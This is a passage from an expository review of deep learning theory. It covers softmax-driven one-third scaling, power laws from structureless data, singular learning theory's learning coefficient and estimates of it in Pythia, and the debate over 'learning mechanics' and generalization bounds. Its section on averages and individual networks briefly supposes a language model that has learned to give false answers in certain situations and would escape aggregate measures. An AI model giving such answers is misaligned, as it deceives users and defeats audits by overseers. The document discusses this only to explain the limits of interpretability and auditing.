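Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, reach a different conclusion from the last step of a language model. This step, the softmax, gives each token a probability proportional to e^score. To make one token nearly certain, the scores must be far apart. Suppose that the output layer already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase the overall size s of its scores. Most predictions are then nearly certain, and the remaining loss comes from cases where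 the top two scores are almost tied. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. The gradient is then proportional to 1/s², and gradient descent gives

ds/dt ∝ 1/s²

Therefore, s grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3), so halving the loss takes eight times as many steps. Large language models see most of their text only once, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of tokens, and the data exponent is also 1/3. The derivation requires only that one token is usually much more likely than the rest.

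The excess loss of Pythia models fell during training as a power law with exponents close to 1/3, and another model family gave similar results. But the size of the Pythia scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall in loss to changes in the direction of the weights, but they have not derived this effect.

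In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore combine this result with superposition and a third mechanism:

loss = E + c₁/n + c₂/L + c₃/P^(1/3)

E is the irreducible loss. The depth term comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), which proposes that many layers do similar work and their errors average out. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that late layers in standard transformers are largely interchangeable. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention* (2026) points out that the proposal does not explain why the layers become similar, and that in simplified transformers with linear attention, the depth exponent depends on the data's spectrum instead.

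Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted the constants to three model families. The fits were good, but the width and depth terms have less support than the data term. For Pythia, they fitted three constants to six models. In the Farseer family, width is exactly proportional to depth, so its results cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

Cagnetta and colleagues observed exponents well below 1/3 in models that also end in a softmax. Liu and Gore suggest that language statistics determine the exponent early in training, when the predicted probabilities are still spread over many tokens, and that the softmax determines it later. TinyStories makes this doubtful, since the next word in a simple story is often easy to predict. The missing irreducible loss and the training procedure may each explain part of the difference. Cagnetta and colleagues trained on each dataset for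 many passes and recorded the best loss, while the one-third law describes progress during a single pass.

### Power laws from data that contain none

Loss can fall as a power law even when the data contains no power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues generated a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links and trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on it. Each step of a walk depends only on the current point, correlations decay exponentially, and no frequencies follow a power law. A power law still fit the loss better than the best exponential curve did, with a mean squared error 7 times lower for model size and 24 times lower for data size.

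They then trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest was bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before. The next was text generated by small transformers, and the last was real web pages.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
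| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents clearly depend on the data, which is hard to reconcile with a universal value of 1/3. They also show a limit of the language-statistics theory. In a bigram text, only the previous token helps predict the next one, so the use of longer contexts cannot explain why the loss keeps falling. The network must still be learning to use that one token, a part of learning that Cagnetta and colleagues assume to be fast. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws may develop in the networks' internal activity, but they did not measure it. They also warn that the random-walk results required careful tuning and that nearly all their fits change with the range of sizes included.

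### Whether architecture and optimizer matter

According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), the conventional view is that changing the architecture affects the constants in a scaling law but not its exponents. But *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) cites models of the forces between atoms, where loss falls more steeply if the architecture respects the symmetries of space. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that exponents can also depend on preprocessing and on whether the network learns features.

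Barkeshli and colleagues found a model size exponent of about 0.50 with the maximal update parametrization and 0.35 with standard scaling. That would be a large effect, but they call the evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also used different batch sizes and context lengths.

Whether the optimizer changes the exponent seems to depend on which quantity is increased. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) increased the size of a linear model with random features. Its loss fell with an exponent of about 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 under natural gradient descent, which corrects for unequal curvature. They leave open whether this difference also appears in large language models.

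In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) increased the data instead. They trained a single softmax layer with seven optimizers and split its loss into one part due to scores that are too small and another due to weights that point in the wrong direction. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, both parts fell with exponents close to 1/3. Under Adam, the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08. But when they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data P, the best loss fell as P^(−0.34) with either optimizer. A single training run can therefore give a misleading exponent for data.

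The quality of the fits limits the evidence from real language models. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that fitting a separate law for each optimizer gave unreliable constants. Fits that used the same exponents for all optimizers, with an efficiency factor for each, were much more stable. This makes them more useful for planning, but does not prove that the true exponents are equal.

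### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly when only one resource grows. The table shows how the reducible part of the loss should fall under each explanation until something else becomes the bottleneck. In the explanations based on dimension and skills, model size enters only as the number of weights, which in a transformer is roughly proportional to Ln², where L is depth and n is width. Their entries for width and depth come from substituting Ln² for the number of weights.

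| Explanation | Only width grows | Only depth grows | Only data grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1/n | no general rule | 1/P |
| Data of dimension d | n^(−8/d) | L^(−4/d) | P^(−4/d) |
| Linear model with n features, spectrum i^(−(1+a)) | n^(−a) | no depth in the basic model | P^(−a) |
| Skills with frequencies k^(−(1+a)) | n^(−2a) | L^(−a) | P^(−a/(1+a)) |
| Superposition, similar layers and softmax | 1/n | 1/L | P^(−1/3) |
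| Language statistics | no gain if data are the bottleneck | no gain if data are the bottleneck | P^(−γ/(2β)) |

An observed exponent alone is not enough to tell which of these rows explains it. A data exponent of 1/3 could come from 12-dimensional data, a spectrum with a = 1/3, skills with a = 1/2, or a softmax. Unless someone measures d or a separately, each theory can be made to fit the result. The fits are also imprecise. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size, the data exponents mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6, although a single value had seemed adequate for all of them.

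Experiments on network shape also do not distinguish Liu and Gore's formula from a theory that counts only weights, because both predict that shape has little effect near the optimum. The formula has separate terms for width and depth, but the loss hardly changes with shape near its minimum. For the Chinchilla models, any width between about 20 and 180 times the depth keeps the reducible loss within 5% of its minimum. A better test would be to widen networks at a fixed depth, deepen them at a fixed width, and tune the learning rate for each shape.

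A more decisive test would change the text while keeping the network and the loss function the same. For example, the text could be generated so that correlations fade faster with distance but the conditional entropy falls at the same rate. The language-statistics formula then predicts a smaller data exponent, while the softmax account predicts 1/3 as long as the next token remains easy to predict. Replacing the softmax and its loss function should remove the one-third law but not change an exponent that comes from the text.

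Training on repeated data would be another way to distinguish the two accounts. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps is the limiting factor, so further passes over a large and varied text should keep lowering the loss. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the noise in the correlations depends on the number of distinct tokens, so repetition cannot reduce it. The loss should therefore level off, and only new text could lower it further.

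## Singular learning theory: why redundant parameters need not hurt

Scaling laws show that language models improve as they gain parameters. But in classical statistics, each extra parameter increases the error on new data unless it improves the fit enough to compensate. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, shows that an extra parameter can add much less to a Bayesian learner's error than the classical theory predicts, or even nothing.

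### Why counting parameters fails

Classical statistics assumes that one setting of the parameters is best and that the loss rises with the square of the distance from it in every direction. With the logarithmic loss of the previous section, each parameter then adds about 1/(2P) to the expected loss on new data. The small Inception network in the first section had 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, so this rule gives an excess loss of 16.5, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The rule is meant for cases with far more examples than parameters, which are rare in deep learning.

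Neural networks violate the classical statistical assumption that the loss rises in every direction away from the best parameter setting. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value without changing the function. The best settings therefore form curves and surfaces along which the loss is constant. Statisticians call a model regular if it satisfies the classical assumptions and singular if it does not.

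### The free-energy formula

Under the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a region of weight space is proportional to the total of exp(−P × loss) over that region, weighted by the initial distribution. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this total, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe proved that, for large P,

free energy ≈ P × loss + c ln P

where the loss is the training loss at the best point in the region and c is the learning coefficient. In a regular model, c is half the number of parameters. In a singular model it can be much smaller. The expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner on new data is about c/P, so c takes over the role that the parameter count plays in classical statistics.

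The coefficient c measures how quickly the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. This volume is roughly proportional to ε^c. The factor exp(−P × loss) removes most settings whose loss is more than about 1/P above the minimum, leaving a volume of about P^(−c), whose negative logarithm is c ln P.

The table shows four simple cases, with every weight between −1 and 1.

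| Loss | c | Settings with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Settings with loss below 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 10% | 1% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| (w₁w₂)² | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.1% |

For w⁴, the loss is below ε as long as w is within ε^(1/4) of zero, so c is 1/4 instead of 1/2. The last row is the loss of a linear network that multiplies its input by w₁w₂ when the correct output is always zero. The loss is zero if either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other, so c is 1/2 for this two-weight network, the same as for one ordinary weight. Because the two lines of zero loss cross, the volume also contains a logarithmic factor, which lowers the free energy by a further ln ln P.

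### From a simple solution to an accurate one

The first term of the formula grows much faster with P than the second. Suppose a network has a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and c = 10, and a more accurate one with a loss of 0.45 and c = 50. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are 569 and 795, so the learner selects the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, they are 5,092 and 4,961, so it selects the more accurate one.

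The change is sudden. With 7,000 examples, the simple solution is about 60 times as probable as the accurate one, but with 7,200, the accurate one is about 110 times as probable as the simple one. The theory therefore suggests that a learner can pass through distinct stages, each with a lower loss and a higher coefficient than the last.

### What the coefficient implies about depth and width

Mathematicians know the exact value of c for very few networks. The most useful case is the deep linear network, which Miki Aoyagi solved in 2024. The next table applies Aoyagi's formula to networks with 100 neurons in every layer and a target that depends on only ten directions of the input.

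| Depth | Number of weights | Half that number | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3,177.5 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,997.5 |

Each added layer lowers the coefficient even though it adds 10,000 weights, until the coefficient stops falling at 90 layers. This agrees with Hanin and Zlokapa's finding that deeper linear networks give the training answers a higher probability. However, they let the data and the network grow together, while in Watanabe's limit only the data grows.

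Extra width also stops affecting c beyond a certain point. If every hidden layer in this example has more than 190 neurons, c is 5,000 at any depth, the same as for a single matrix. The depth-to-width ratio does not appear in the formula, which depends on the individual layer widths and on how many directions the target uses.

Much less is known about nonlinear networks. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) calculates c for networks with polynomial activation functions, at points that meet certain conditions. At these points, c is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries, such as the rescaling of a neuron. Rescaling removes only one parameter per hidden neuron, so c stays close to the classical value. It can be far below that value only if a smaller network could also represent the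 target. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on c for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. There is no comparable formula for deep nonlinear networks, so the theory cannot yet predict their best depth or width.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of c for the neighbourhood of a single trained network and showed how to estimate it. Starting from the trained weights, they run Langevin dynamics with small batches of data and add a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

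c ≈ (P/ln P) × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights)

The sampler runs at a temperature of ln P. Noise at temperature T raises the total loss by an average of T/2 per weight if the loss is a parabola, and by T/4 if it is w⁴. Dividing the increase by the temperature gives the coefficients in the first table. If the network has many flat directions, the noise moves the weights a long way but barely raises the loss, so the estimated coefficient is small.

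Lau and colleagues checked the method on 545 random linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's exact values, whether the sampler started from the true weights or from weights found by gradient descent. The researchers had to tune the sampler separately for each range of sizes, and the data came from linear networks of the same kind.

They also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The true coefficients of this network are unknown, so only the differences between runs can be interpreted. Rescaling the weights without changing the function can change sharpness but not the exact coefficient.

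### Stages in small transformers

If training resembles the Bayesian sequence of solutions, the estimated coefficient should change when a network learns something new. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tested this on a two-layer language model with about three million weights in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They divided training at the points where the estimated coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

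| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads, the parts that read from other positions, began to look one token back |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads learned to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what had followed it |

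The fifth and last stage showed no significant change. A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It ignored the examples for the first 1,000 steps and learned to use them over the next 39,000. Other random seeds gave similar stages. Simple measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries between the stages in this model.

The estimated coefficient also fell during some stages. The usual Bayesian account does not explain this, because it predicts that each new solution has a higher coefficient. In the second transformer, the estimate fell markedly between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many weights in the normalization layers went to zero and predictions for unusually large inputs got worse. A lower coefficient at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an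 open problem. These changes coincided, but the evidence does not show that one caused another.

### Larger models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For the largest, one estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. A network with a low coefficient should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights, because more of the settings near its trained weights work equally well. They tested this by comparing the estimates with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, a straight line relating the two quantities explained at least 98% of the variation within each model.

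This is less impressive than it looks. In most of the models both quantities rose steadily during training, and two steadily rising curves usually correlate well. The theory also predicts how many bits each weight needs:

bits per weight ≈ (c/number of weights) × log₂(1/allowed rise in loss)

The estimates of c were only in the hundreds. In the largest model, a c of 500 would mean less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are unrealistically small for such large models. The experiment therefore supports using the estimates to compare checkpoints of one model, but not relying on their absolute values.

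In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun ran a more demanding test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They divided a Pythia model with a billion weights into 144 components and studied it at 154 points in training. They first switched components off and found 26 that help the model complete nested brackets. They then measured the loss around each component's weights.

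The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained network. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little besides the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore used only nearby weight settings that preserved the predictions.

Within this region the loss was almost exactly bowl-shaped in the directions where it rose, so the estimate amounted to a count of the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold set by the sampling temperature and the size of the neighbourhood. But the curvatures ranged continuously from large to small, so the count kept changing with the threshold. Changing the setting that controls the threshold by a factor of 100 raised the estimate about sixteenfold.

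A component's total curvature tended to change at the same points in training as its effect on the model's predictions, with a median correlation of 0.51. But replacing each component's effect with that of the typical component still gave a correlation of 0.50, so most of the correlation came from a trend across the whole model. At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked the components by importance moderately well, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text.

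Other work measures susceptibilities, which describe how a component responds when the mix of data changes. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses them to find structure in language models, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies them to networks trained on physical data. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to connect training data to the structure that forms in a network. Ji and colleagues also cite an application to a nine-billion-weight model that scores language models' answers.

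### Objections and replies

Like the theories of the proportional regime, this one describes a posterior that gradient descent does not sample. A Bayesian learner switches to another solution as soon as its free energy is lower, however far away it is, while gradient descent has to find a path there. Proponents reply that they use the posterior only to probe the loss around each point on the training path. They also cite a 2023 study by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, in which small networks jumped between ways of encoding data under both Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues still call the link between the two kinds of learning an analogy and say that the general connection is not yet understood.

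The estimates also depend on the sampler. For the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues chose another temperature because the only one with a theoretical justification made the estimates unstable. The estimate can also be too low if the sampling step is too small, or too high if the step is too large. Proponents keep the settings fixed and compare estimates within one training run, assuming that any bias stays the same throughout. Ji and colleagues' results make this assumption harder to accept without checking how far the samples have moved.

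Even an exact coefficient might be of limited use, because it describes learning as the amount of data goes to infinity. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that in networks with many weights the approximation can be very inaccurate for realistic amounts of data. The approximation also requires the flat directions to be exactly flat. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². The true coefficient is 1/2, because the second term dominates close to zero. But that term matters only once there are about 100 million examples, and with far fewer the learner behaves as if the coefficient were 1/4.

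Proponents can reply that approximate flatness is what matters in practice, and that the temperature sets how finely the sampler distinguishes differences in loss. The coefficient then varies with temperature. The observed scaling laws also suggest that language models are far from the limit, because their data exponents are mostly well below the 1 implied by c/P. A long series of switches to more accurate solutions could produce a lower exponent, but the formula alone does not predict its value.

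The most basic objection concerns what the theory takes for granted. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a low coefficient shows only that a function is easy for a particular model to represent, not that it is a sensible guess about the world. Lau and colleagues give a clear example in their reply. A model with one weight w between 0 and 1 computes

f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂

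where f₁ simply copies its input and f₂ is a table of random answers. Near w = 1 the loss is a parabola and c is 1/2, while near w = 0 it rises as w¹⁶ and c is 1/16. The model therefore needs only an eighth as many examples to learn the random table to a given accuracy. The theorems apply to it just as they do to a neural network.

Lau and colleagues agree that the coefficient measures complexity relative to a model. They suspect that neural networks differ from this artificial case because their weights act more like the code of a program than like a dial between two fixed functions, but they offer no proof. Daniel Murfet, who helped develop the local coefficient, replied to Skalse that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all. He said it does not explain why neural networks generalize on natural data, because nobody knows why their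 coefficients should be low there. Murfet thought the theory was mainly valuable for studying sudden changes during training, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful for that.

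## Do these results amount to a theory?

The frameworks described so far start from different assumptions and often hold in different limits. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that these frameworks are nevertheless becoming parts of a single theory. Several of the fourteen authors did work described in earlier sections, including Arthur Jacot on the tangent kernel and Jeremy Cohen on the edge of stability, so they are arguing for their own field.

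### A mechanics of learning

Some researchers expect a theory that they call learning mechanics. The name compares the gradients that change a network's weights to the forces that move objects in physics. The theory would predict aggregate quantities, such as test loss or sharpness, for typical networks rather than the worst case.

The paper offers five lines of evidence. Some models, such as deep linear networks and kernel regression, can be solved exactly. Taking width and depth to infinity simplifies networks and sometimes preserves what matters. Simple laws describe some measured quantities. Theorists can separate the effects of many training settings from the rest of training. Finally, very different networks often behave alike.

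Earlier sections covered most of the first four, but the paper gives further examples. At the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer responds in nearly the same way to all images of a class, and the average responses for the classes are equally far apart. If we double both the batch size and the learning rate of stochastic gradient descent and take half as many steps, training follows nearly the same course. For optimizers like Adam, the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size.

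The fifth line of evidence comes mostly from large models. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. If networks generally converge in this way, a theory developed for one should carry over to others. But Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues that found the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

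They also set seven standards for the theory. It should be fundamental (starting from the equations of training), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble about where it stops working. A comprehensive theory would cover training, hidden representations and final weights together, and no existing framework comes close to that.

The paper acknowledges other gaps. There is no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights (as deep linear networks are) and its inputs (as linearized networks are). No framework reliably predicts scaling exponents in realistic settings. Nobody has a mathematical description of natural data, an agreed definition of a feature, or a general measure of the simplicity that networks seem to prefer. It is also unclear why Adam trains language models better than plain stochastic gradient descent. The paper lists ten open problems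 of this kind and predicts that the theory will solve them within a decade.

### Explaining what was already known

A writer who posts as LawrenceC reviewed the paper on the online forum LessWrong that month. *Quick Paper Review* (2026) finds a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. According to the review, this research has so far been useful mainly for producing more research that explains known facts. *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the related complaint that theorists often invent separate explanations for puzzles such as double descent, although there is little evidence that many of these puzzles arise in real applications.

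Some of this work has produced new results, so the complaint that it only explains known facts is too sweeping. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues used a calculation about random networks to train one with 10,000 layers, a depth nobody would have tried by accident. Karkada and colleagues predicted whole learning curves from the statistics of images. LawrenceC soon softened the verdict in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), after reading the early papers on signals in random networks. LawrenceC accepts that this work led to the maximal update parametrization and forms a tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still considers the strong version of the claim far from established. To establish it, a theory would have to explain why networks with more weights than they need generalize, why particular architectures work and which features they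 learn.

Most of the successful predictions concern small networks, and those tested on large networks usually cover only one or two numbers. Other predictions failed, such as Roberts and Yaida's estimate of the best depth.

People disagree about how much a young theory should explain. In a comment on another of LawrenceC's posts, *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), Dmitry Vaintrob compared the field to physics before the Second World War. He argued that a critic could have complained that none of the tools of the time explained the sun even approximately, but those tools were on the way to a theory that did. LawrenceC replied that physicists of the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of, where its energy came from and what it might eventually become. Deep learning has regularities such as scaling laws, and some rough limiting cases, but hardly any account of how training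 produces capable systems.

LawrenceC wants more investment in theory, but argues that learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions too far and that proponents of a new approach should be able to name an insight that older theories lacked. Feature learning at infinite width seems to be such an insight, since networks in the neural tangent kernel limit don't learn features.

### Was theory needed for the scaling rules?

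Both sides agree that the clearest practical result is the maximal update parametrization, which lets engineers tune a small model and reuse its learning rate in a large one. The review objects that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or with a simple model of a linear network. It adds that the deep learning engineers LawrenceC had talked to did not find academic theory useful for language models.

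The second half of this objection is weak. A calculation with a simple model is still a derivation, and Simon and colleagues explicitly prefer simple insight to technical complexity. But the objection does show that the practical result needs much less mathematics than Yang and Hu's theorems contain. Those theorems also classify every stable limit in a large family of scaling rules.

Researchers could probably have found a rule for width by experiment alone, by measuring the best learning rate at several widths and fitting a curve. But each type of layer has its own initial variance, multiplier and learning rate, and searching over all of them at every width would take a lot of computation. Theory reduced the possibilities to a few. For depth it left two main candidates, and researchers needed experiments on transformers to choose between them. Atli Kosson and colleagues found that weight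 decay may explain much of the transfer in long training runs, which also supports the critics, because a rule can work for reasons other than those in its derivation.

It is hard to establish how widely companies use the rules. Imbue, an AI company with which Simon is affiliated, wrote when it announced the paper by Simon and colleagues that the parametrization is "now used in production-scale LLM training". Imbue did not name a laboratory or a model, and it has an interest in the claim because it supports the research. LawrenceC's conversations with engineers suggest otherwise, but his review does not identify the engineers or give their number. The published tests are better evidence that the rules work than of who uses them. The largest test described earlier used the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights.

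Simon and colleagues name two more applications: using the tangent kernel to estimate which training examples influenced a given output, and designing optimizers. LawrenceC counters with an example from outside the field. Simple models of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, and at least one leading laboratory uses versions of them in production. That work needed far less mathematics than the scaling theorems. But small solvable models are also the first of the paper's five lines of evidence, so the example is a stronger objection to elaborate theory than to theory in general.

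### Averages and individual networks

An average over networks cannot show what a particular network has learned. Two language models could have the same loss and sharpness even if only one has learned to give false answers in certain situations. The review concludes that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside a given network, let alone of auditing it. The scaling rules don't help much either, since they only keep the size of signals stable, as a commenter on LawrenceC's second post observed. LawrenceC agreed that their main use is probably not in safety.

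Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They divide the study of networks into three levels, comparing learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs from the pixels of an image, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues conclude that a mathematical theory will not describe such functions directly, so the levels should stay separate.

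The theorists' best reply is that a theory of training could help interpretability researchers work out when their assumptions should hold. These researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions in a layer's activity, that a mechanism occupies a limited part of the network, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complex mechanisms are built from simpler ones. If one of these assumptions fails, an audit based on it could miss something important. Theorists have already analyzed some mechanisms that interpretability researchers discovered, such as the attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token.

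So far this is mostly a promise. The paper lists the definition of a feature among its open problems, and theorists can hardly prove when features correspond to directions before they agree on what a feature is. Ji, Wang and Sun's attempt to connect singular learning theory with the parts of a billion-weight model also shows how hard it can be to get from aggregate measurements to individual mechanisms.

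### Data or networks

One commenter on the review concluded that the missing part of the theory probably lies in the data, because sophisticated theories of networks have had trouble explaining language models. The commenter gave the example of writing Ruby code, which is clearly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. Nobody knows a principled way to calculate that similarity in advance from the tasks' loss functions alone.

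LawrenceC answered that the experiment with random labels had already made the importance of data clear in 2016. The commenter had also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no learning method beats another on average over all possible datasets. A method that works on real data must therefore suit the structure of those data. But LawrenceC pointed out that a rock does not generalize however good its data are, so generalization depends on the method as much as on the data.

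The learning curves that Nikhil Vyas and colleagues measured support this reply. Networks and their tangent kernels had different exponents on the same data, so a description of the data alone could not have predicted both. When Barkeshli and colleagues changed the text but kept the architecture the same, the exponents also changed. Simon and colleagues are therefore right that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of learning.

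The first of these hardly exists. *thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic response by a researcher in the field, reports having found no satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate it mentions is the single-index model, in which the answer depends on the input only through one direction:

y = g(w·x)

Here w is the direction and g is any curve. In this model, only a few directions in the data matter. Researchers have worked out how the shape of g makes w easier or harder to find. Photographs and text have more structure than this.

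The most successful recent predictions measure a few statistics of the data and derive the rest. Karkada and colleagues used the covariances of images and the make-up of the target function, and Cagnetta and colleagues used two decay rates of text. This approach doesn't require an explanation of why images and language have those statistics, but it does require knowing which statistics matter to a given learner, and these seem to differ between kernels and transformers. Predicting exponents would be such a good test because each exponent depends on the combined effects of data, architecture and training.

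### Do existing statistics already explain generalization?

All of these arguments start from the premise that deep learning needs a new explanation. Wilson (2025) rejects this premise for the best-known puzzles in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Wilson argues that overparametrization, double descent and the ability to fit noise without much harm all appear in simple models, and that statisticians have had theorems that apply to them for decades.

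The central idea is that a model can be flexible enough to represent almost any function, as long as it has a soft preference for simple ones among those that fit. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The fit is nearly a line when the data lie on a line, but the polynomial can still pass through every point when the data are pure noise. In another of Wilson's tests, a polynomial of order 15 with such a penalty did at least as well as an ordinary one of order 15 and one of order 2, for every target and amount of data tried. A Gaussian process also reproduced the behaviour of networks trained on partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

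The theorem behind this view assigns every function h a prior probability p(h) before anyone sees the data. For one fixed function, the chance that its error on new data exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2Pε²), where P is the number of examples. Now allow a total failure probability of δ and give each function the share δp(h). Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

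error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2P))

A natural choice is to give high prior probability to functions that a computer can store in a small file. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 10 percentage points for a network that compresses to 1,400 bits. The bound rises to 26 points at 10,000 bits and is useless beyond about 144,000 bits.

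This bound passes the test that the classical bounds failed. Anyone with the images and a network that fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes can recover the labels, so the network's file must usually contain at least 166,000 bits. The bound is then above 100 points, as it should be. A network that has learned a regular pattern may need a much smaller file, however many weights it has.

Refined versions, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, average over many similar networks and need fewer bits. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used one to guarantee, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. By comparison, the small Inception network in the first section had an actual error of about 14%. Wilson also reports useful bounds for language models with billions of weights. Some recent bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger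 trained models can compress to smaller files.

The theorem does not explain why simple functions tend to be right. Its guarantee applies equally to any function that was assigned a short code in advance and then fits the data, even a table of random answers. This is consistent with the argument of Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem connects simplicity itself with generalization. Wilson answers that networks and natural data both favour functions with short descriptions. That is an empirical claim, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks favour them more.

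### How well the measures predict

One test of existing theory is whether its measures rise and fall with the actual error. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), also by LawrenceC, describes a failure that Nagarajan and Kolter found in 2019. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST and calculated several bounds based on the size of the trained weights. As they added training data, the test error fell but the bounds rose.

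They also proved that a whole class of bounds fails in a linear example. Each input consists of a weak signal, which reveals the right answer, and a million noise values. The classifier takes one training step on 1,000 examples, and it is correct when its score is positive. Its score for a training example is then the sum of, say, 0.5 from the signal and about 1 from noise it has memorized. New examples have different noise, so they score about 0.5 and are also classified correctly. But if we reverse the noise in the training examples, they score about −0.5, and the classifier gets every one wrong.

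The reversed training set is just as likely to occur as the original. So for almost any training set, a classifier trained on the same set with its noise reversed gets every example in the original set wrong and nearly every new example right. A guarantee that covers all such classifiers at once must allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points between training and test accuracy. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons trained to distinguish between two spheres of slightly different radius.

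The example does not rule out bounds based on compression. One could delete the million noise weights and keep the few that carry the signal, and the compressed classifier would fit in a short file and have a good guarantee. But the guarantee would apply to the compressed classifier, and someone would still have to show that the original behaves like it on new data.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested such measures more broadly. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on Fashion-MNIST and found that varying the optimizer and learning rate barely changed its test error. They calculated measures including the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along all routes from input to output.

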